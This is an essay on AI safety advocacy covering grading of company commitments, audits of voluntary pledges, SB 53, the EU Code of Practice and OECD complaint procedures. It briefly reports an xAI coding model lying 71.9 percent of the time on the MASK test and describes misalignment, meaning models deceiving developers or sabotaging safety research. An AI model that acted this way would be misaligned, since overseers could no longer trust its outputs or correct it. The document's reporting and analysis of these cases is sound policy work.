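Later research on human rights treaties also gives material pressure a large role. Thomas (2014) reviewed this research in a lecture, *Transnational dynamics of human rights violation and protection*, and said that international campaigns work best on states vulnerable to social and material sanctions. Ratifying a treaty improved conduct in partly democratic states with independent courts, but the most repressive states did not become less repressive after signing.

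AI companies can't send their critics to labour camps, so in that respect they are much easier to pressure than the Soviet government was. But they can wait out criticism if it doesn't drive away staff or customers or cause legal trouble, and the wait can be long. Fourteen years passed between the Helsinki Final Act and the revolutions of 1989.

### Grading a commitment

Before relying on a commitment, an advocate can copy out the exact sentence, save a dated copy of the page, and grade the sentence on six points:

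- Precision: would two careful readers agree on whether the company had kept it?
- Observability: can anyone outside the company find out?
- Deadline: is there a date, or an event such as a model's release, by which the company must act?
- Named owner: which person or body has to act, and who answers for a failure?
- Ease of revision: can the company change the words alone, quietly and at once?
- Legal force: can a court or regulator do anything about a breach?

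A simple grade of good, partial or none for each point is enough. Adding the grades up would be a mistake, because precision and observability matter most for a complaint. If nobody can tell whether the company has kept a promise, nobody can show a breach, even if the promise is backed by law. The other four points mostly determine how easily the company can get out of a promise after a breach has been shown.

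Before accusing an institution of breaking a commitment, an advocate can easily test how precise the commitment is by asking two colleagues to judge independently whether it was kept. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had two researchers independently judge whether companies had kept each part of a set of pledges. The two agreed 75.6 percent of the time, and the team blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording.

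The procedure gives very different results for four well-known AI texts.

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". No observation could settle whether the company is complying. The mission still has some legal force, because OpenAI began as a charity and state attorneys general can hold a charity to its purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions before OpenAI restructured in 2025.

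The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are more specific. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and outsiders can rarely tell when a model has crossed one. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and anyone could check whether they had done so.

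The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before it releases any model that reaches the "high" capability level. The trigger is fairly clear, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

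SB 53 gives such a framework legal force by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. This requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size, which may worry more about an investigation and the publicity around it.

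| | OpenAI's mission | Seoul commitments | OpenAI's framework alone | The framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Observability | None | Good for publication, poor for conduct | Partial | Partial, with penalties for misleading statements |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 for publication | Before release | Before release |
| Named owner | OpenAI | Each signatory | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The same, with the company legally liable |
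| Ease of revision | Hard | Easy, since companies set the thresholds | Easy | Easy, but the company must publish its reasons |
| Legal force | Some | None | Little | Fines |

SB 53 improves the last two rows a good deal, but not the first. It requires a company to follow its framework but doesn't make that framework any clearer. OpenAI could therefore answer the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by disputing what its own wording meant.

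A vague text can still be useful alongside a precise one. The countries applying to the EU cited its ideals to explain why their membership mattered, and cited the Spanish and Portuguese cases to show that the EU was treating them differently. An AI safety advocate could likewise quote a company's mission to explain why a safeguard matters, and base the accusation on the company's framework.

### How well companies keep their pledges

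In the most detailed audit, Wang and colleagues examined the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and researching risks to society. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

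The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 percent, but eleven zeros and no full marks make that impossible.) They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent.

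The promises that companies kept most often tended to be cheap or good for business. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92 percent, but half the companies made no such models and passed automatically. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and no company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand the technology.

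These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments did not require disclosure, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private, so one that scored zero may still have done the work. Other scores may be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

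The audit also can't show that the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed next averaged 45, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. In research on human rights treaties, Thomas describes "strategic ratifiers", governments that sign because the praise is immediate and the drawbacks are distant or unclear. A company that signs a voluntary pledge at a summit may do so for the same reason.

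In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy, out of the twenty that had by then signed the Seoul commitments. Publication was the easiest commitment to check, and eight signatories were missing from the list. It doesn't cover whether the twelve companies follow their policies.

Even an imperfect audit gives advocates something specific to ask for. At least one company had met each of the requirements on protecting model weights. Anthropic, for example, disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Advocates can ask the other companies why they can't disclose as much. Some evidence suggests that such scorecards help. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an earlier index of technology companies' respect for users' rights, which found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information.

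### How institutions get out of commitments

According to Schimmelfennig, a target can try to escape entrapment by playing down the standard, reinterpreting it, questioning whether it applies, or appealing to a competing value. Most AI companies can also rewrite their promises without anyone's permission.

A narrow reading of a commitment, like the one OpenAI relied on over GPT-5.3-Codex, is the hardest to counter after the fact. An advocate who spots an ambiguous clause should ask the company in writing what it means before a dispute starts. The company may not answer, but if it does, it will have trouble adopting a different reading later.

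An institution can more easily avoid a commitment by staying silent about it when outsiders can't check its progress. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power) over four years to keeping superintelligent AI under control. The pledge had a number and a time limit but no public accounting. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team responsible after both its leaders resigned. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. On the grading scheme, the pledge scores well for precision and badly for observability. A request for a yearly figure would have been most useful in 2023, when OpenAI was getting credit for the pledge.

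Withdrawing a commitment is more honest, and harder to fight. In 2018, after staff protests over a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed both promises from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. They were appealing to a competing value, as Schimmelfennig would predict. Google had broken no law, so critics could quote the old promises but had nobody to enforce them.

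A company can keep a policy in place but change what it requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to do this regardless of what other companies did. It argued that the world might end up less safe if careful developers paused while others continued, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new version promised regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals. Outsiders can check more easily whether a report has appeared than whether a company would have paused, but they have lost the most important promise in the old policy.

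Wang and colleagues found that companies often take documents down or bury them deep in their websites, so it is important to keep a dated copy of every version. An advocate can then show what has changed and ask about it while the people who made the decision are still there.

### Whether enforcement leads companies to promise less

A serious objection to this approach is that companies that suffer for breaking precise promises may learn to make vague ones, or none. A company whose lawyers expect every sentence of its safety framework to be quoted in a complaint will write "we aim to" instead of "we will". SB 53 may encourage this, because companies write the frameworks it enforces. Thomas notes that some states have similarly withdrawn from human rights treaties when compliance became too burdensome.

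How much is lost depends on whether the company would have kept the promise anyway. If it would have, scaring it into vagueness does damage, because staff and customers lose a standard that was guiding its conduct. A promise the company would have dropped under pressure mainly gave people false confidence, and they are better off without it. The three cases above don't show that enforcement drives companies to retreat. No regulator was enforcing OpenAI's compute pledge or Google's promise on weapons, yet the companies abandoned them or let them lapse. Google and Anthropic both cited competition as a reason for their changes. Enforcement may add to that pressure, but as Wang and colleagues point out, there is still little evidence on how voluntary and mandatory approaches to AI compare.

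Advocates can reduce the risk by reserving their harshest criticism for concealed breaches. If a company gets the same treatment for openly revising a promise and explaining why as it would for quietly ignoring it, the next company will stay quiet. An open revision still deserves an argument about the company's reasons and what it will do instead.

A legal minimum is better protection, since a company can't promise less than the law requires. SB 53 provides part of one. It requires a large developer to publish a framework covering a list of subjects, including how the developer sets risk thresholds and applies safeguards. The developer can't avoid the law by publishing nothing, but it can still set the thresholds very high.

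## Helping officials write laws, codes and standards

The wording of SB 53 that lets AI companies choose their own risk thresholds came out of more than a year of drafting and bargaining. Advocates who take part in drafting can affect what everyone else can later hold a company to.

### From first draft to guidance

The work starts with finding out who is writing the text. This is often a legislative aide, a career official or a panel of outside experts rather than the politician whose name is on it. The job also passes from one body to another. In the United States, Congress passes a law, an agency writes detailed rules to carry it out, and a White House office reviews the important ones. Federal agencies issued 3,410 rules in 2015, about 30 for every law Congress passed that year, according to Susan Yackee's *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019).

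It helps to start early, because other people may have settled the main questions by the time an official consultation opens. Agencies talk to interested groups before they formally propose a rule, often off the record. Yackee and colleagues studied 36 Department of Transportation rules and found signs that groups which spoke up at this stage influenced what the department proposed. Some apparently stopped it from proposing rules they disliked.

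The next step is to learn what the drafter needs, which may be a workable definition, an example from another country or an answer to a critic. Most drafters have very little time. The director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group that closed in 2025, estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. That is too little time to turn a long report into a clause, so the advocate should bring one already written. CAIP said three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, including one that expanded the powers of a safety office.

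Officials are most likely to accept modest edits. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of US rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies granted more than half of the requests for clearer language, but a much smaller share of the requests for changes of substance. Clearer language can still matter a great deal, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

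The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, whose work features in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, particularly when comments come from coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

Somebody then has to keep reading the text until it is final, because legislators can remove a clause in the last week. They also need to read the guidance that agencies issue afterwards to explain how they will apply the law. At some agencies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, guidance outweighs formal rules.

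### Lobbying as a subsidy

Political scientists long found it odd that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers an explanation. A legislator cares about many subjects but doesn't have enough time or staff to work on all of them, while a lobbyist specialises in one. By supplying research, draft speeches and news of what other legislators are planning, the lobbyist enables a friendly legislator to do more on that subject without having to change anyone's mind.

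In the model, each legislator has a limited amount of effort and divides it between one issue and everything else, according to how much they value progress on each. Lobbying increases the effort available to the legislator without changing those values.

An example with invented figures shows why the choice of legislator matters. Two offices each have 100 hours of staff time a month. One spends 10 hours on AI and the other spends 60, and each would keep the same proportions if it had more time. An advocacy group now gives each office 10 hours' worth of AI research that its staff would otherwise have done themselves. Each office effectively has 110 hours:

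- The less interested office does 11 hours' worth of AI work, a gain of 1 hour. It uses the other 9 hours it has saved on different subjects.
- The keen office does 66 hours' worth, a gain of 6 hours.

The same gift produces six times as much extra AI work in the keen office. A group can reduce the leakage by making its help depend on the office's own effort, for example by offering an hour of help for every hour the staff spend on AI. An office that still spent 10 hours would then get 20 hours' worth of work, and might decide to spend more. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this kind of matching grant, since staff must put in some time to use what a lobbyist brings.

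The model implies that a group should help its strongest allies most, especially effective ones such as committee chairs. It should mostly leave opponents alone, because it cannot take staff time away from their offices and any research it gave them would be wasted. Helping undecided legislators is risky because they may not use the help for the group's cause.

Hall and Deardorff think direct persuasion makes sense only when a legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is likely to decide the matter, and the result is in doubt. Even then, a friendly colleague may be more persuasive than a lobbyist. The lobbyist can help by finding out which members are wavering and why. Public pressure can still affect firm opponents, who may put less work into their opposition if voters start paying attention, even if they keep voting the same way.

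This helps explain how an AI safety charity with no votes or campaign money can get meetings. But rich groups still have an advantage, because they can afford more analysts and lobbyists and so can help more allies. Policy may then favour those groups even if no legislator does anything improper.

Hall and Deardorff proposed a theory of the US Congress and left most of its predictions for others to test. The theory also assumes that a group already has legislative allies it can help. Where no legislator cares about AI risk, someone has to create that interest first, and the theory is little help in doing so.

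### Three ways to handle a meeting

Charbel of CeSIA described three approaches to meeting officials in 2026, based on experience in France and in international forums.

An advocate using the "bazooka" delivers a prepared message regardless of what the official wants to discuss. Charbel thinks many technically trained newcomers do this because they believe time is short. This approach can work in a parliament, but in a ministry it may end the relationship with the official.

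A useful assistant first finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if the subject is only loosely related to AI risk. The assistant might make an introduction, or write a short note explaining that a measure is politically safe because another official document already uses the same language. The danger is that the assistant spends months on other people's priorities without ever raising their own.

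After enough of this, the official may start calling with questions, and the assistant becomes a trusted adviser who can talk frankly about the risks. But an adviser has something to lose, and may keep quiet about anything unwelcome. Charbel accepts that an advocate who never says what they believe becomes a sycophant. Another person working in French AI policy made the same criticism more strongly, warning that such advisers can end up slowing progress. The critic recommended explaining openly what one thinks and why, so that trust depends on being right rather than on offering political cover.

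The useful assistant provides a subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense, but often to an official who doesn't yet share the group's aim. Under their model, much of this help would go to other causes. Charbel is betting that the help also earns enough trust to change the official's mind later, which is plausible but untested.

### Who gains from consultations

A group without private access can still answer a public consultation. US agencies must publish most draft rules, invite written comments from anyone and consider them, but they do not have to act on them. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. The influence of business also grew with its share of the comments.

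One reason is that companies do more of the detailed work. The law professor Richard Pierce describes two studies of this in *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, published in The Regulatory Review. Wendy Wagner and colleagues examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings, and most of the changes favored them. Kimberly Krawiec studied the rules that carried out the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Banks and their associations had 93 percent of the meetings with officials, and their comments were carefully researched. Comments from the banks' opponents were short and general, and mostly insulted the banks.

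Haeder and Yackee's *Influence and the Administrative Process* found a similar pattern in more than 1,500 regulations under White House review, which were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied.

These correlations don't show that business controls the agencies. Firms usually bear the costs of a rule and often know most about the subject. Susan Yackee found that business influenced the 36 transport rules but did not dominate, possibly because state and local governments gave officials other information. Business also did worse than citizen groups in Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall's study of 70 EU acts. Agency rules get much less public attention than legislation, which may explain some of the difference.

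Some groups respond by asking thousands of supporters to send the same letter. In *Lost in the Flood*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied 1,049 of these campaigns across 22 EPA rules from 2012 to 2017. The agency replied to the vast majority, but the rules seldom matched what the campaigns wanted.

The same organisations often send both form letters and technical comments, so the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord thinks it is a mistake to treat the two as competing tactics. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* therefore looks at whether whole coalitions got what they wanted. It reports little evidence that public campaigns directly helped them. However, members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when groups mobilised the public, and coalitions backed by more legislators did better. Those legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. Groups may also decide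 whether to campaign based on their chances of winning, which makes the effect of campaigning hard to measure.

An AI safety group with few staff should probably focus on one detailed comment with proposed wording, and ask its supporters to write to their legislators rather than to the agency.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to put safeguards in place before training their most powerful models. It passed the legislature easily. Industry groups and prominent California Democrats in Washington, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

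Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by their cost and computing power, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and he called for an evidence-based approach. Three of the bill's supporters, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024), said in a joint statement that they would keep working on legislation.

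Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 and said he was watching the group closely. When the group's final report came out in June, his office changed the bill to "more closely align" with it, according to Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025). This put Newsom in much the same position as the EU governments Schimmelfennig studied. He had called for safeguards and commissioned the report, so he would have struggled to explain a second veto.

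The bill had also become much weaker. The table shows its main changes, based on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and the sources discussed below.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Disclosure only | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Required, after a delay | Dropped |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent threats | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
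| Liability for harm caused by a model | Yes | No | No |
| Highest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Wiener openly gave up liability, ending one message about the new version with "No liability", as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports. The audits, which would have checked whether companies were following their own safety plans, stayed in the bill until amendments removed them in early September. Wiener had added them to carry out the expert group's recommendation on outside assessments, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Transformer's *California's latest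 AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that removing them made OpenAI's complaints about stifling innovation look even weaker.

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, found that the final version also let companies redact trade secrets from their safety reports and no longer required them to report stolen code unless the theft led to physical harm. When its reporters asked Wiener about late changes to the bill's whistleblower protections, he could not recall key details. Advocates can't assume that even a bill's author tracks every clause.

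The California Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September. The final law kept published safety frameworks, incident reporting and some whistleblower protection. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and OpenAI and Meta made mildly approving comments, but trade groups whose members include some of the big developers still asked for a veto. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as good for both innovation and safety.

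It is hard to say what changed Newsom's mind. SB 53 still selects models by computing power and companies by revenue, so it did not address the main objection in his veto message. The expert report gave him a reason to sign, but the lighter duties and smaller fines also made the bill much easier to sign. Advocates got a law that a governor would accept, but lost the provision that would have made it easiest to enforce.

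### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, which began in autumn 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, chaired the group on technical safeguards. All participants could comment on the drafts, but the big developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

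Civil society groups had mixed results. An early draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks to consider, and the final code, published that July, kept four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,
- loss of control,
- cyberattacks,
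- harmful manipulation.

Groups worried about catastrophic risks therefore did better than those concerned with fundamental rights. The code also kept outside evaluation of the most powerful models, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. But companies send their full safety documents to the AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. That makes the code less useful than SB 53 to an outside watchdog.

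Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In late 2026 enforcement is only a few months old. The AI Office's staff will now decide how strictly to read the code, and advocates who stopped work when the text was finished have missed this stage.

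### The Hiroshima questions

CeSIA's clearest claim to have changed an official text concerns the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. The framework is a list of questions that AI companies answer publicly. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly rich countries, runs it. Charbel says CeSIA got questions added on whistleblower protection and on the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become unreasonable unless adequately reduced.

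The wording of the threshold question, as Charbel gives it, closely follows the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to set thresholds at which such risks would be "intolerable". This fits his advice to offer officials language already used in another official document. It also makes the claim more believable, since the request was easy to grant.

Charbel described CeSIA's concrete results as publicly checkable, or soon to be. Comparing the old and new questionnaires can show whether the questions changed, but the evidence that CeSIA was the reason is Charbel's own account. The critic from French AI policy doubted that CeSIA had caused the wider successes Charbel's post described. Charbel replied that CeSIA was absent from most of the rooms where those decisions were made, and claimed credit only for a few specific items, including the Hiroshima changes. Even if CeSIA deserves full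 credit for those changes, companies can answer the questions vaguely, and joining the framework is voluntary.

### How the work fails

Industry can do more of this work than safety groups can. A safety group with two policy staff can't take part in as large a share of meetings with officials as banks did over Dodd-Frank, and AI companies can also offer officials technical knowledge that nobody else has. Small groups do better when they pick a few clauses and stick to them.

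Access can also end with an election. Newsom's last term as governor ends in January 2027, and anyone who spent years getting to know his staff will have to start again with his successor's. SB 53 is a statute and will remain in force, whereas President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office. Advocates with good access should therefore try to get their proposals into law while they still have it.

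Congress can override state laws. This power, called preemption, divided AI safety advocates in October 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz and the AI industry wanted Congress to block state AI laws. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Anton Leicht, who had argued against building a mass movement, proposed that safety advocates accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier AI, even if that meant abandoning allies who cared more about children or jobs. Leicht expected those subjects to crowd out frontier safety as AI became a bigger political issue, and the industry's campaign funds to become more threatening, which would weaken the safety groups' bargaining position.

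Shakeel Hashim argued against this in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Supporters of preemption had failed to get even 50 votes in the Senate and would probably need 60 next time. Democrats would demand exemptions, for child safety and much else, and each exemption would lose Republican votes. Hashim also thought betraying allies would make it harder to find new ones, just when safety groups would need them most. He proposed a smaller trade, in which Congress would pass federal rules on frontier safety and override state laws on that subject alone.

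Both sides agreed that it was worth trying to get something into federal law soon, but they disagreed about whether the advocates' position would improve with time. Hashim argues that if Leicht is right that frontier safety will lose attention, the coalition becomes more valuable. However, Hashim's smaller deal could replace SB 53 with a weaker federal rule. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so those laws were at risk even without a deal.

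Disagreement can also do damage outside negotiations. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, interviewed about 30 people in the field in 2025, mainly in Britain. Most did not know what other organisations were doing. One said that incompatible requests made civil society seem unable to agree on what it wanted, which made it easier for the government to do nothing.

CAIP closed because it could not raise enough money. It had held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and run eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. It wanted strong legislation, including licences for the most advanced AI, but also drafted smaller measures such as whistleblower protection.

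A former employee at first blamed funders who preferred research, and estimated that advocacy gets less than 3 percent of the money spent on AI safety. Some funders feared that advocacy would make the issue partisan, and donations to American groups that mainly lobby aren't tax-deductible. After talking to people who knew the funders, the employee put more of the blame on CAIP itself. It had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and disagreed internally about its direction, and two members of its founding team left early.

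The employee could not say how much difference CAIP had made. Much of its work was meant to build relationships that would matter in a future crisis, so it had little to show funders in the meantime. Its staff compiled internal documents for any successor, but a new group would still have to get to know the congressional offices.

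## Filing complaints and going to court

A rule on AI safety does little good if nobody acts when a company breaks it. Officials can't watch everything, so enforcement often starts with a complaint from outside. A complaint needs four parts:

- a rule or promise that binds the company,
- evidence that the company broke it,
- a body with jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over the company and the subject,
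- a remedy that this body can order.

Complaints about AI companies often lack a precise promise, strong evidence, or a regulator with the specific job of enforcing the promise. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputes from Watchtower, the Midas Project's public tracker of company safety policies. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. The promise was precise and the evidence was strong, but SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so no regulator had the specific job of enforcing the framework.

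The difficulty with Google was getting evidence. In its framework, the company promises to run new safety evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it, and later added that it had run additional evaluations. Outsiders could not check either statement. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

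A complaint under SB 53 could also fail at the start if it relies on the wrong document, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote a separate text, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers this framework much thinner than the policy because it defines levels of risk without binding the company to any safeguards.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

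The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI had all four parts, although OpenAI disputed what the rule meant. The rule came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which SB 53 requires the company to follow. The Midas Project read it as requiring safeguards against misalignment for a model rated "high" for cybersecurity. Misalignment here means a model working against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging safety research. The safeguards had to cover OpenAI's own use of the model as well as its customers'.

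Most of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, explains that the model passed the thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests. OpenAI was not certain the model deserved the "high" rating but applied it as a precaution. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, the document meant to show that protections are sufficient.

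OpenAI argued that it did not need to meet that standard yet, because it had meant the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. In the system card, it conceded that the framework's wording could suggest that a "high" rating was enough to require them, and promised to clarify the wording.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also told Nolan that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model already led global rankings for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the framework's wording was clear, as did Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

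One finding in the system card helps the complainants. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This doesn't prove long-range autonomy, because CAISI's experts were using the model to look for software flaws, not testing whether it could work alone. But a regulator could reasonably ask OpenAI why the finding didn't change the company's assessment.

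The legal argument could go either way. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project if they treated a safety framework similarly. But they also tend to narrowly interpret laws that impose penalties, and OpenAI could argue that it had no fair warning of the stricter reading.

Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, which is 730,000 times the $1 million maximum for a single fine under SB 53. A ruling on what the framework required would probably matter more, because OpenAI would have to follow it for later models.

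There is no public sign that the attorney general has acted on the complaint. His office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and SB 53 gives outside groups no way to force a decision. In July 2026, more than five months after the complaint, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

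### How often complaints succeed

SB 53 is too new to have a track record, but several older procedures let outsiders accuse an institution of breaking its own standards or a regulator's. The results of those complaints suggest what an AI safety group should expect.

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are governments' recommendations to companies on subjects such as human rights and disclosure. Fifty-two countries have a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints that companies have ignored the guidelines. It can mediate, recommend changes and, in some countries, declare that a company did not follow the guidelines, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

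OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) gives enough detail to follow the 56 complaints that these offices closed in 2025:

| Stage | Complaints | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Office accepted the complaint | 30 | 54% |
| Parties entered mediation | 12 | 21% |
| Parties reached agreement | 7 | 12.5% |

The number of mediations comes from the OECD's statement that 40 percent of accepted complaints went to mediation. Only three mediations, a quarter of the total, produced an agreement, so the other four agreements were apparently reached without formal mediation.

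One complaint in eight ended in a remedy, if an agreement counts as one. In seven cases that ended without an agreement, the offices found that the company had breached the guidelines, so a quarter of the complaints led to an agreement or a finding against the company. Neither outcome guarantees change. When the offices checked on their recommendations in six older cases, they found that two companies had fully carried them out and two had done nothing. They reached no conclusion in the other two.

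Success looks much rarer if it means leaving victims better off. OECD Watch (2015), a network of civil society groups that wants the system reformed, examined 250 complaints from the previous 15 years. Only three improved conditions for victims, and another 13 percent had some other benefit, such as a better company policy. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2021* counted two full agreements among 22 complaints from communities and civil society groups. Its *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* found that the offices accepted the great majority of such complaints but brought about only three agreements.

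Who files a complaint seems to affect whether it is accepted. In 2025 the offices accepted 86 percent of the 14 closed complaints that involved non-governmental organisations, but only 39 percent of the 28 from individuals. The OECD suggests that individuals may have trouble building a viable case or may misunderstand what the offices can do. Both groups complained about similar subjects, so careful preparation probably explains some of the gap.

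Even good complaints can take years, and an AI company could release many new models in that time. Cases that ended in 2025 took 29 months on average, about twice the recommended time. In April 2021 an alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch office about Uber, partly over how it blocked drivers from its platform. The parties couldn't agree on terms for mediation. Four years later, in May 2025, the office found that Uber had fallen short on drivers' earnings, on the fairness and transparency of its blocking decisions and on consulting drivers.

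A finding sometimes helps the two sides reach an agreement later. Three groups complained to the British office in 2019 about Bonsucro, an organisation that certifies sugar producers, over alleged abuses in Cambodia. The office found in 2022 that Bonsucro had breached the guidelines when it readmitted a Thai sugar company as a member. After the office contacted both sides again in 2024, they resumed talks in January 2025 and then reached an agreement. AI safety groups may soon have more use for this procedure, because the OECD adopted guidance on responsible AI in 2026.

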